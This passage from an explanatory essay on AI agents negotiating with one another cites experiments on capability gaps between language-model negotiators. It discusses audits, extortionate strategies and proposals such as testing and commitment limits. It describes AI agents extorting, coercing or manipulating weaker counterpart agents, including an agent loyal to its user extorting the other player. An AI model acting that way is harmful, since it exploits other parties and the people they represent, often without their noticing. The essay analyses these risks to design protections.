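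| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 1.29, 0.43 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Alternating tit-for-tat and defection | 1.1, −0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Free-fall contract, ten effort levels | 4.1, 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the required share catches extortion, but it and the two rules on the right also reject a contract that makes the worker better off. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate how the learner would otherwise have done, but it doesn't show harm on its own.

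### Stronger and weaker models at the bargaining table

Recent experiments measure how much a weaker AI agent can lose in a negotiation. The agents follow instructions and do not retrain between deals, so the results reflect differences in bargaining skill rather than shaping. Any rule about shaping would also have to account for these differences.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models negotiated the prices of real products, such as cars and electronics. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. As sellers, GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 about 12 times as much. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

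In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The agents worked in four parallel markets without human intervention. In two of them, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the mean price was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals.

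The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers in a friendly market with small stakes, so the gap could be different among competing companies.

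Random assignment made it possible to compare these trades with what a better agent would have obtained, and the harm appears only in that comparison. A floor that only required people to do at least as well as they would with no deal would probably have caught few of these trades, because an owner whose agent sells a lamp too cheaply may still prefer the sale to keeping the lamp.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus when two OpenAI models played each role.

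| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model took more in either role. Upgrading the seller moved the split by 7 to 14 percentage points, and upgrading the buyer moved it by 3 to 10. Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model.

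Between companies, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its share of the surplus. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91%, so equally capable agents can reach very unequal deals. Instructions mattered even more. Buyers got about 67% when the prompt made them the more patient side and 26% when it made the seller more patient. The models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When sellers were much more patient, buyers got 40%, compared with 13% in equilibrium.

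Weaker models also made outright mistakes. The least capable tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the gaps may have changed.

### Who should bear the burden

Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check for the weaker models, which would reject any contract that loses money. This is the easiest way to protect a learner, because its owner needs to know only its own costs and revenues. However, it protects the learner only from doing worse than it would with no deal.

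Stronger protection has greater drawbacks. A learner with no swap regret is safe from a shaper that changes strategy, but it gives up the gains from the ten-level contract and remains exposed to extortion. Refusing extortionate terms can work if the shaper adapts, but the learner loses income while it holds out. Several learners facing one platform may have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues still see value in protecting them. A marketplace owner can collect data on every seller's algorithm, while the sellers may not know exactly how the owner makes its money. If the owner gains nothing by changing its strategy over time, the sellers don't have to predict what it will do next.

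The same imbalance is a reason to put some of the burden on the shaper, which has the records and can easily run a control group. But the shaper benefits from a low baseline, so it should not choose the baseline. A sensible division would have the shaper keep the logs, an outside body set the control policy, and the learner's owner run the profit check.

A developer that accepts such a rule alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Against naive learners that always cooperate, an agent that gives up extortion with a factor of 3 earns 1 per round instead of 1.29, so it would need 29% more partners to earn as much in total. If learners' owners could verify the rule, they would have good reason to switch to that developer's agent, since their learners would earn 1 with it instead of 0.43. But the *Project Deal* participants couldn't tell that a weaker agent had cost them money, so owners may not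 notice extortion or look for an agent that avoids it. Without certification or a rule that covers every developer, a developer that complies may lose business.

### What researchers propose

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents with different goals may come into conflict. They point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Making each agent serve its own user faithfully doesn't prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent perfectly loyal to its user might extort the other player.

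Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers test how well models cooperate, how vulnerable they are and whether they manipulate other agents, and that researchers check whether these tests predict behaviour in deployment. For shaping, this would mean pairing a new agent with learners of several kinds before release and reporting the learners' payoffs as well as the agent's own. Hammond and colleagues also call for research on ways for agents to reward one another and on secure protocols for their interactions. On governance, they list new forms of documentation, infrastructure for AI agents, restrictions on development and deployment, and liability for harms that arise from several systems together.

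Other proposals address the gap between agents directly. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) is named for the gaps that could open up when some people have no AI agent, or have fewer or weaker ones than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses others' suggestions to give everyone access to a basic agent, or to have agents carry credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability. It argues that an easy solution is unlikely, and that agents could reduce other inequalities, particularly online platforms' power over their users.

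A basic agent would help most with the mistakes that Liang and Xu found in the weakest models. Matching partners by capability looks less promising, because they also found large differences between equally capable models, and even between two copies of the same model. Such matching would also separate partners who could both gain from trading.

Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting agents' power to commit themselves, because commitments make threats and extortion possible. That could conflict with other remedies, since safe Pareto improvements and a shaper's promise to keep one fair strategy both depend on binding commitments. A narrower limit could prohibit an agent from locking in its demands unilaterally but allow commitments that take effect only if the other side makes a matching one, as in the agreement between the two parliaments.
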